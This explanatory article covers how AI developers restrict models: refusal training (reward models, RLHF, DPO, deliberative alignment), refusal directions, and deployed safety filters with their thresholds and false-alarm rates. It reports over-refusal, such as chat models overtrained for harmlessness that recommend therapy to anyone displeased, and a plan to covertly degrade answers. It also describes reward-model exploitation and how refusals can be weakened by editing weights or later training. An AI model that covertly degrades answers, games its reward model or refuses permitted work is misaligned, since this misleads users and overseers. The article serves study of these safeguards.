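In 2019, OpenAI was already more concerned about what people would do with a fluent model than about the text it was trained on. A fake news article or a phishing message works best if it is well written and polite. The feared misuse was then mostly text that deceives or hurts people, but it now includes technical work such as writing an exploit. OpenAI shares Anthropic's concern about this danger and checks users of its cyber-capable models.

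The 2026 entry lists only the subjects of Fable 5's special filters. A developer can deal with hateful requests through refusal training instead, so the list is not evidence that developers have stopped caring about offensive language. Older harms also remain, and more capable models can make them worse. A model that writes convincing phishing messages is more dangerous if it can also write the exploit that goes with them.

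### Do some restrictions mainly protect the company?

Critics have doubted OpenAI's and Anthropic's motives from the start. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the digital rights group EFF accepted that the debate about automated text was important but objected to hints of danger without evidence. *Behold Mythos!* mentions similar doubts about the Mythos models, with some observers seeing Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a way to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology.

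The critics had a more specific complaint about Fable 5, because two of its restricted subjects concern possible competitors. One is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers and can save a rival much of the work. The other is the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on that subject without telling the user, using methods that included changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

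The first of two objections was to the secrecy. A researcher who compares models, or tests one for safety, could publish wrong results without knowing that the developer had weakened the answers. Anthropic gave way on this point the day after the announcement. Since then the model has openly declined such requests or passed them to a less capable model, with a message to the user.

The second objection was to the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept. *Behold Mythos!* compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's own. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic apparently wanted to stop competitors, particularly Chinese ones, from developing models with Claude's help. Preventing that could serve the public, since a rival could copy the model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But this argument also suits Anthropic,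 and it is much harder for outsiders to check than a claim about exploits or pathogens. The Batch similarly objects to the limits on building AI but considers it reasonable to keep the full model from the public while security teams prepare.

The developers' best reply is that somebody has to set limits, and a company that runs its own model can restrict certain uses, watch for misuse and cut off people who abuse the service. Nobody can do this once the weights are public. OpenAI's researchers made this case in 2022. Anthropic admits that its filters catch some legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to flag fewer harmless requests over time.

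OpenAI's researchers conceded in the same passage that this arrangement reduces transparency and concentrates power, because the company decides where to draw each line. That is a good reason to treat the restrictions separately. If Anthropic had no competitors, the case for limits on hacking and weapons would be just as strong, but the case for limits on distillation and AI development would be weaker. A company that imposes limits on distillation and AI development should therefore have to produce more evidence that they benefit the public.

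## How is a model trained to refuse?

Once a developer has decided which requests its model should decline, it has to turn that decision into examples and scores for training. Meta described its procedure in unusual detail in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open-weight chat model Llama 2-Chat. The company started with written examples, then had people compare answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. Reflection AI followed the same outline for Beam in 2026, but used other models for much of the judging.

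### Written examples of refusing and helping

Meta's annotators wrote requests that might provoke a harmful answer, along with the answer the model should give to each. Under their guidelines, an answer should deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. The annotators also wrote ordinary requests with helpful answers, and Meta trained the model on a total of 27,540 examples of both kinds.

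The model learns from these examples almost as it does in pretraining. The penalty for each token is again −log *p*, but Meta counted it only for the tokens of the answer, so the model is trained to decline the harmful request but not to write it. A few thousand safety examples were enough for the model to write safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own.

Reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only if the model sometimes writes one, which is a good reason to train it on examples first. Reflection AI describes the process with an equation inspired by population genetics. In it, *s* is the share of answers that show some behaviour, such as refusing, and *g* is the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], change at a rate of about 2*k* · *g* · *s*(1 − *s*), where *k* is a constant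 for the training set-up. With the same advantage, the log-odds grow about 90 times as fast when the model refuses one time in ten as when it refuses one time in a thousand. The company reports that the equation predicted whether unwanted behaviours would spread or fade under different rewards.

### From ranked pairs to a reward model

Written examples show the model one good answer per request, but not which of two imperfect answers is better. Meta's annotators therefore wrote a request, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose the better one. They also rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta collected over a million such comparisons, some for helpfulness and some for safety.

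In 18 percent of the safety comparisons, annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47 percent. In the remaining 35 percent, both were unsafe and the annotators chose the less bad one. Meta left out pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second language model that gives each answer a score instead of writing text. If *y*₁ is the preferred answer to request *x* and *y*₂ is the other one, the pairwise loss is

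loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Meta also subtracted a margin from the difference, larger for pairs that the annotators had rated as clearly different, so that the model had to score such pairs further apart.

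Reward models agree with people much more often on easy pairs than on hard ones. Meta's safety reward model picked the answer annotators preferred in 94.3 percent of the safety pairs where one answer was rated "significantly better", but in only 55.3 percent of those where the difference was negligible. Across all the safety pairs it agreed 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the disagreement arises because people disagree with each other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its paid crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

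### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

The reward model can now score as many answers as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chat model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Meta also used a simpler method, in which the chat model wrote several answers to each request and was then trained on the highest-scoring one.

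The aim is to maximise

E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀),

where E[*R*] is the average reward. *P* is the model in training and *P*₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL term is the average of ln[*P*(*y*|*x*)/*P*₀(*y*|*x*)] over answers that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would seldom have written. The coefficient β sets how much this drift costs.

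The penalty is there because the reward model, having been trained on a limited set of answers, makes mistakes. A chat model that drifts far enough may produce odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives this problem, called over-optimisation, as the reason for OpenAI's penalty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

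Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the chat model gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chat model was exploiting that reward model's errors.

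Developers choose very different values of β, though the values aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using 0.05, and reducing it to 0.0325 with larger reward models because better reward models are harder to exploit. The penalty can be almost irrelevant. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and the KL term usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. On their scale, people would prefer an answer with a 0.1-point lead only 52.5 percent of the time. They suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

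#### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. The model that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to *P*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β). Rearranging this gives a reward equal to β · ln[*P*(*y*|*x*)/*P*₀(*y*|*x*)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a request. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the developer can replace *r* in the pairwise loss with the β · ln term. DPO then trains the chat model on the ranked pairs with ordinary supervised methods, making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. If β is 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. DPO is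 simpler to run than PPO, but in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the collection, so it never corrects mistakes that the model begins to make during training.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict

Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into helping with a crime or using toxic language, and chose the *more harmful* answer. Anthropic then trained the reward model to prefer the less harmful one.

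A reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. This suggests that people often disagree with the model for a systematic reason. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the answer with a detailed plan is more helpful, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness data will score it higher. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem, particularly for larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion.

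The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness returned in reinforcement learning. Many early versions of the chat model gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. To score very well on harmlessness, a model only has to recognise harmful requests and reply "I can't answer that". Helpfulness takes much more skill and improves more slowly.

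The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so the later turns contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The model could learn what to avoid, but had little to learn from about what a good answer looked like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they compared to a hostage negotiator. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness requests in training, and recommended that others ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead of the worst.

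### Llama 2's two rewards

Meta responded to the same conflict by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer. Meta used the safety score if either of these conditions was true, and the helpfulness score otherwise:

- Meta had flagged the request as likely to provoke an unsafe answer.
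- The answer's safety score was below 0.15.

Suppose a user wants a line to use on a colleague at a party, and the model could answer with a cruel insult, a gentle joke or a flat refusal. The scores below are invented, and bold type marks the answer with the highest reward:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward, threshold 0.15 | Reward, threshold 0.25 | Reward if the request is flagged |
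|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel insult | 0.20 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gentle joke | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.90 |
| Flat refusal | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.95** |

At Meta's threshold, the insult's safety score of 0.20 is just high enough for its helpfulness score of 0.85 to be used instead, so the insult ranks first. If the threshold were 0.25, the insult's reward would be 0.20 and the joke would rank first. If Meta has flagged the request, only safety counts, so the flat refusal ranks first, even though the joke is nearly as safe and much more useful. Meta converted the rewards to another scale before using them, but this doesn't change their order.

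A weakness of the rule is that, without a flag, it can compare one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score. If the refusal in the example had a helpfulness score of 0.10, the insult would beat it by 0.20 to 0.10, even at the higher threshold. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described answers with high helpfulness and low safety scores as an unsolved problem with Meta's method.

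On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55 percent of the unsafe answers scored that low. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also penalise more harmless ones. Most unsafe answers in that test came from requests designed to provoke them. Meta flagged requests of this kind in training, so the threshold served mainly as a second check on requests nobody had flagged.

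For flagged requests, training depends on the safety model distinguishing a useful safe answer from an empty one. Meta mixed 10 percent helpfulness data into that model's training data and found that this especially helped when the model compared two safe answers.

*Llama 2* shows the effect of the whole procedure with a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model, trained only on written examples, wrote a plausible message from a traveller who had been robbed. The final version declined, explained why, and offered to help with something legitimate.

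### Written principles in place of case-by-case judgements

Hiring people to judge answers is expensive, and they often disagree, so developers now have models do much of the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and had a language model compare its answers, guided by a short list of written principles. To change what counts as harmful, a developer can rewrite a principle and run the comparisons again, without hiring people to relabel thousands of conversations.

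*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for a model that judges whether answers are harmless. The model must reply yes or no based on whether an answer is offensive or discriminatory, whether it helps with a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. Only the first criterion concerns the kind of language that people blame on toxic web text.

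A model judge applies the same written principle every time, so its decisions are more consistent, but its mistakes can also be more systematic. If the principle is vague, or the judge always rates long apologies higher, that flaw will affect every comparison the chat model learns from.

#### Reasoning about a policy

Principles can also guide the model's own reasoning. In a simple version of this, called context distillation, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a difficult request, which led the model to write a safer answer. Meta then trained the model to give that answer without the added sentence. Some answers got worse because the sentence influenced the model too strongly, so Meta kept a new answer only if its safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

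Reflection AI used a more elaborate form for Beam, based on Deliberative Alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. It works in these steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the company's safety policy, and writes several answers with the reasoning behind them.
2. A judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrites the reasoning so that it discusses safety principles in general terms and doesn't recite the policy.
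4. The company trains Beam's safety model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the policy.

The model therefore has to learn the principles well enough to apply them without being shown the text. Some training conversations contain harmful content in earlier turns, and the model learns to refuse from that point on. Only 1.6 percent of the examples at this stage were about safety, and because they were short, they made up 0.2 percent of the tokens.

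In the reinforcement learning that followed, safety tasks made up 5 percent of the mixture, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. A judge passed the model if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused or redirected a harmful one. This avoids Meta's problem of weighing two scores against each other, because the correct kind of response to each request is set in advance. But somebody still has to decide which requests are harmful, which is hardest when a request is ambiguous.

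Reflection AI also ranked its principles for when they conflict. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no instruction may override them. Accuracy and following instructions come next, and general helpfulness comes last.

#### Merging a safety model with a capable one

The company applied this safety training to a separate model rather than directly to its best coding model. It made two copies of a partly trained Beam and trained one on coding, science and tasks that use software tools, and the other on safety, accuracy, following instructions and conversation. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that its teachers give to each token. Averaging the two sets of weights instead can damage both models' abilities.

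Training the safety model separately let the company adjust it in short runs, with people regularly checking the results, while the much larger coding run continued. However, the merger undid part of the refusal training. Reinforcement learning had raised the safety model's score for refusing harmful requests by 8.3 percent and lowered its score for answering harmless ones by 10.5 percent. The merger then lowered the refusal score by 4.4 percent and raised the answering score by 9.9 percent. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refused harmful requests about 3.5 percent more often than the model trained only on examples, and answered harmless ones about 1.6 percent less often. The merger had therefore reversed most of both changes, as the company had also seen repeatedly in earlier versions.

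### What refusal training changes inside a model

Refusal training makes abusive answers unlikely, but probably leaves the model able to write them. One reason is that in the formula behind DPO, the ideal model's probability for an answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*R*/β), a factor that can be tiny but is never zero. Similarly, in Reflection AI's equation, *s*(1 − *s*) approaches zero as an unwanted behaviour becomes rare, so further training reduces that behaviour less and less.

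The models' behaviour also suggests that training selected from existing behaviour more than it replaced it. InstructGPT and the instruction-trained models in Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu's tests could still write toxic text when asked to or when given an opening that called for it. Bai and colleagues found that their trained models' gender biases were strongly correlated with those of the models they had started from, and resembled what the starting models produced when sampled with less randomness. This second finding is indirect evidence, because it concerns bias rather than insults.

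Meta chose not to remove toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining corpus because it expected to train the model to refuse. A classifier gave about 0.2 percent of the corpus's English documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Meta wanted a base model that could also be used to detect hate speech, and it had observed that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer safety examples. That observation agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan text.

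#### Directions for refusal

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's internal activity. They calculate a direction, which is the difference between the model's average activity on requests it should decline and its average on harmless ones. Earlier work had suggested that one such direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 sets of requests, including hateful requests, requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions overlapped only partly, by 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

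But strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for missing information or changed the subject. Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the model's internal activity down into smaller features. Many kinds of refusal share a core of these features, and each also has some of its own.

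This helps explain why harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless requests that resemble them. If much of the decision to refuse depends on one shared control, making the model more cautious about hateful requests can also make it more cautious with a moderator who quotes one. However, training can adjust a model more finely than this kind of steering, and the three models in the study have only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

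### How long does the training last?

Researchers can strengthen or weaken a representation linked to refusal, and weakening it makes models refuse less. Anyone with a model's weights can change them, so a developer that releases them cannot count on its refusal training to survive.

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally, as they did in Beam's merger. Meta saw a similar loss in an unrelated skill when its third round of reinforcement learning left the model worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had used only answers from the previous round, and it fixed the problem by including the best answers from all earlier rounds. Any later training can weaken what the model learned before, including how to refuse, if it contains too few examples of it.

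Refusal can fail in a different way in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several small open-weight models refused harmful requests well with reasoning switched off but poorly with it switched on. Training them to reason had therefore not erased their ability to refuse, but they often failed to use it when they reasoned first.

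Chen and colleagues therefore trained six models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. They recorded which requests a safer model refused and trained a small classifier to predict those decisions. During training, an extra component had to predict the classifier's output from the reasoning model's internal activity just before the chain of thought, which pushed the model to represent the decision at that point. The component was removed after training. Before this training, the models failed to refuse between 26 and 67 percent of 313 requests that violate common safety policies. Afterwards, they failed to refuse between 3 and 7 percent, and their results on mathematics and science questions stayed about the same.

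This seems to contradict Reflection AI's approach, in which the model reasons before refusing. Chen and colleagues compared their method with two others that train models on safe reasoning, and theirs usually did better. But they didn't test policy-based reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, and they used much smaller models than Beam. An early decision is also more likely to be wrong when a request only sounds harmful, because the model hasn't yet thought about the context.

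Developers have good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, because the model can probably still produce what it refuses to write, and the next round of training may change which requests it refuses. A separate check on the request doesn't depend on the model refusing. Bai and colleagues built an early version, which measured how far the chat model's internal activity on a request was from its activity on ordinary helpful requests. Without having seen any harmful examples, the check scored a random harmful request as farther away than a random harmless one about 85 percent of the time, and with ten examples this rose to 94 percent. But because it used the chat model's activity, the developer would have to refit it whenever that model changed, which isn't necessary for a filter with its own weights.

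## How do filters around a deployed model decide what to block?

As in refusal training, the developer of a separate filter first decides what counts as harmful and collects examples. A classifier then learns from the examples to score each new text, and a threshold on the score determines what the filter does with the text.

### From a written policy to training examples

Anthropic's filter against chemical weapons began as two lists in ordinary language, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. The harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The harmless list is essential for limiting over-refusal because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might flag all chemistry.

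Language models then wrote most of the training examples:

1. A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote requests covering both lists.
2. The same kind of model answered them, and another model discarded any accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic translated and paraphrased the results so that the classifier would see the same meaning in many wordings.
4. The company added ordinary harmless requests, which it had collected from contractors and not from its users.

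If Anthropic wants to cover a new danger, it can edit the lists and generate new examples.

Alibaba's Qwen team used both people and models to prepare 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard, a family of downloadable classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes including pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the classifier from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger. Instruction-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated those with a base model.

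A filter's policy determines whether it would stop the request for an insult aimed at a minority. Qwen3Guard has a category for unethical acts that includes insults and hate speech, so it should flag the request. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter should let it through and leave the refusal to the model.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that a request is harmful. If missing a harmful request does damage *h*, and blocking a harmless one does damage *c*, blocking is the better choice when *p* · *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *c*, or in other words when

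*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block everything with a score above 1 percent. Most requests just above that threshold are harmless, so a weapons filter can block a request that is very probably innocent and still work as its developer intended.

Instead of blocking a request, a developer can allow it, show a warning, or reroute it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. A fallback reduces the damage of a false alarm because the user still gets an answer. If it cuts that damage to a fifth, the best threshold in the example falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. So a developer that uses fallbacks has reason to flag more requests.

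Nobody knows *h* and *c* precisely, so developers tend to decide how many false alarms they will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their request and answer filters and kept the pair that caught the most harmful cases within three limits on the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that a system flags). The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to this rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The rate could be at most 5 percent on single WildChat messages, and the filters could add at most 5 percentage points to it on a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

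An earlier prototype without such limits, which Anthropic had designed mainly to let nothing harmful through, refused about 44 percent of traffic on the company's chat site. The later chemical-weapons filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. When Anthropic applied the improved method to a wider policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

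### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and a filter catches 95 percent of those:

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 500 |
| All flags | 10,094 | about 595 |
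| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 16% |

More than 99 in 100 of the first filter's flags are wrong. The second filter raises a twentieth as many false alarms, but five in six of its flags are still wrong. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, its share of correct flags would rise only from 16 to 17 percent. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

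The catch rate in this example is realistic for some tests. Sharma and colleagues report that a model with their filters refused more than 95 percent of machine-written attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The figure of 100 harmful requests is an assumption, and the real number will vary by service and subject.

Because of this arithmetic, a single flag is a poor reason to close somebody's account, and results from test sets are hard to apply to real traffic, as with Mendu and colleagues' test of web pages. In one of the Qwen team's tests, 862 of 1,412 requests were harmful, so about 99 percent of flags from the first filter in the table would be correct there.

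### Requests, finished answers and answers in progress

A filter on requests can act before the model runs, but it has to predict whether the answer would be harmful. Some developers let borderline requests through because the model will probably answer them safely, while others block them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests this difference as one reason why test sets vary more in which requests they label harmful than in which answers they do.

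A filter that checks finished answers has more information to use. However, most chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, and checking only the finished answer would make users wait. A streaming filter avoids this delay by updating its score as the text grows and stopping the answer when the score crosses the threshold, though the user may already have read the beginning. Text can also get through if the software that acts on the score fails. In Anthropic's prototype, a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer.

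An answer can also be harmful only because of the request it replies to. For example, "The second one" is harmful if the user has asked which of two insults would hurt a colleague more. Anthropic's 2025 design had one filter for the request and another that checked only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks it again together with the answer as the answer is generated. This made the filter harder to evade but used about 50 percent more computing power, because a larger model had to check the answers.

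#### Judging an unfinished text

Streaming also complicates training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the classifier has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50 percent, because half of the exchanges that contain it are labelled harmful.

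Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each position in the text in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the classifier's score there before its conversion to a probability. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The classifier is therefore penalized very little for rating the shared paragraph as harmless and raising its score only when the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight. This is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so one odd word can't trigger a flag.

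### A cheap check first, then a stronger one

Running a second language model on all traffic is expensive. The filters of 2025 added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model they protected. Most requests are plainly harmless, so a lightweight check can clear them and leave the rest to a better classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a lightweight first layer rejected most image regions that didn't contain the object.

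The first check can wrongly flag harmless requests at a rate that would be unacceptable in a single filter, because flagged requests go to the second classifier instead of being refused immediately. But it must miss few harmful requests, because the second classifier doesn't check what the first one lets through.

Anthropic's newest published design uses a probe for the first check. The protected model already produces many numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

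In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combined their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. It flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, clearing about 99 percent of what the probe had passed on. The probe needs this correction because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did in earlier tests. Combining the scores works well because the errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

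The table compares this system with the earlier designs. It gives each one's computing cost as a percentage of the 2025 design's cost, and the percentage of real traffic it flagged:

| Design | Computing cost | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036 |
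| Probe first, larger classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Most of the last saving comes from replacing the small classifier with a probe. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier took about a third of a unit and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, for a total of 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent, for a total of about 0.055, or an eighth as much. If the 2025 design still added about 24 percent to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

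The improvement in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent it reported in 2025, but most of that fall must come from changes other than the new design, such as different thresholds or a different policy, because its own rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073 percent. The probe system also flagged slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, so its main achievement is the lower cost.

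The 0.05 percent includes any requests that were harmful, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. It is also an average over all requests. If all 500 flags in a million requests fell on 10,000 questions about chemistry and biology, 5 percent of those questions would be flagged. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

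#### The filter on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter on Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how a probe checks the model's activations on every request and sends anything it flags to a second model, which evaluates the input and the output. The checks also cover everything else the model processes, including files and search results, so a user can trigger the filter with text that somebody else wrote.

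The action depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the rules for this model and its successor:

| Flagged subject | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | No fallback, with safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Falls back to Opus 5 |
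| Certain work on building leading language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |

After a fallback, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The less capable model has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If the user switches back while the flagged message is still in the conversation, the filter may flag it again.

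A filter can't tell whether a user means to attack a system or defend it, so Anthropic bases the decision partly on the form of the code. Opus 5 may look for weaknesses in source code, but the filter blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that attackers more commonly search compiled programs. This rule probably works because defenders usually have their own source code and outsiders often don't, but it will also stop researchers who legitimately examine other companies' software.

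### Open classifiers and the "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard let any developer add a filter without building one. Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 categories that Meta took from its own usage policy, and labels it safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard has nine categories and a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. An operator can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A children's homework service might choose strict mode and a tool for historians might choose loose mode, and neither would have to retrain the filter.

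The Qwen team had few examples that people had labeled controversial, so it used disagreements between models to assign the label. It split its data in half and trained two classifiers on one half. One saw a larger share of safe examples and the other a larger share of unsafe ones, which made one stricter than the other. If the two disagreed about an example in the other half, the team labeled it controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore marks cases near the boundary of one company's policy, which may not be the cases that different communities would argue about.

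The label does help with test sets that follow different policies. Without it, a version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 70.2 on OpenAI's lenient moderation test and 86.1 on the stricter Aegis test. With it, the loose mode scored 80.2 on OpenAI's test and the strict mode scored 90.9 on Aegis. But each mode did worse on the other test than the version without the label, so operators have to choose the mode that fits their policy.

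The next table gives average F1 scores on seven English tests of requests and seven of answers, using the team's results for each test:

| Classifier | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each test | 90.0 | 83.9 |

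The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the last row as the classifier's average, but an operator can't choose the mode after seeing the correct labels. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard does slightly worse than PolyGuard on requests. It still leads on answers, and its lead over Llama Guard is large.

Part of that lead may come from differences in policy. On the Qwen team's own Chinese test of politically sensitive requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and Qwen3Guard 88.6 in strict mode. The team trained Qwen3Guard to apply a category for false claims about governments, historical events and public figures, so Llama Guard's low score mainly shows that Meta's policy doesn't match Alibaba's.

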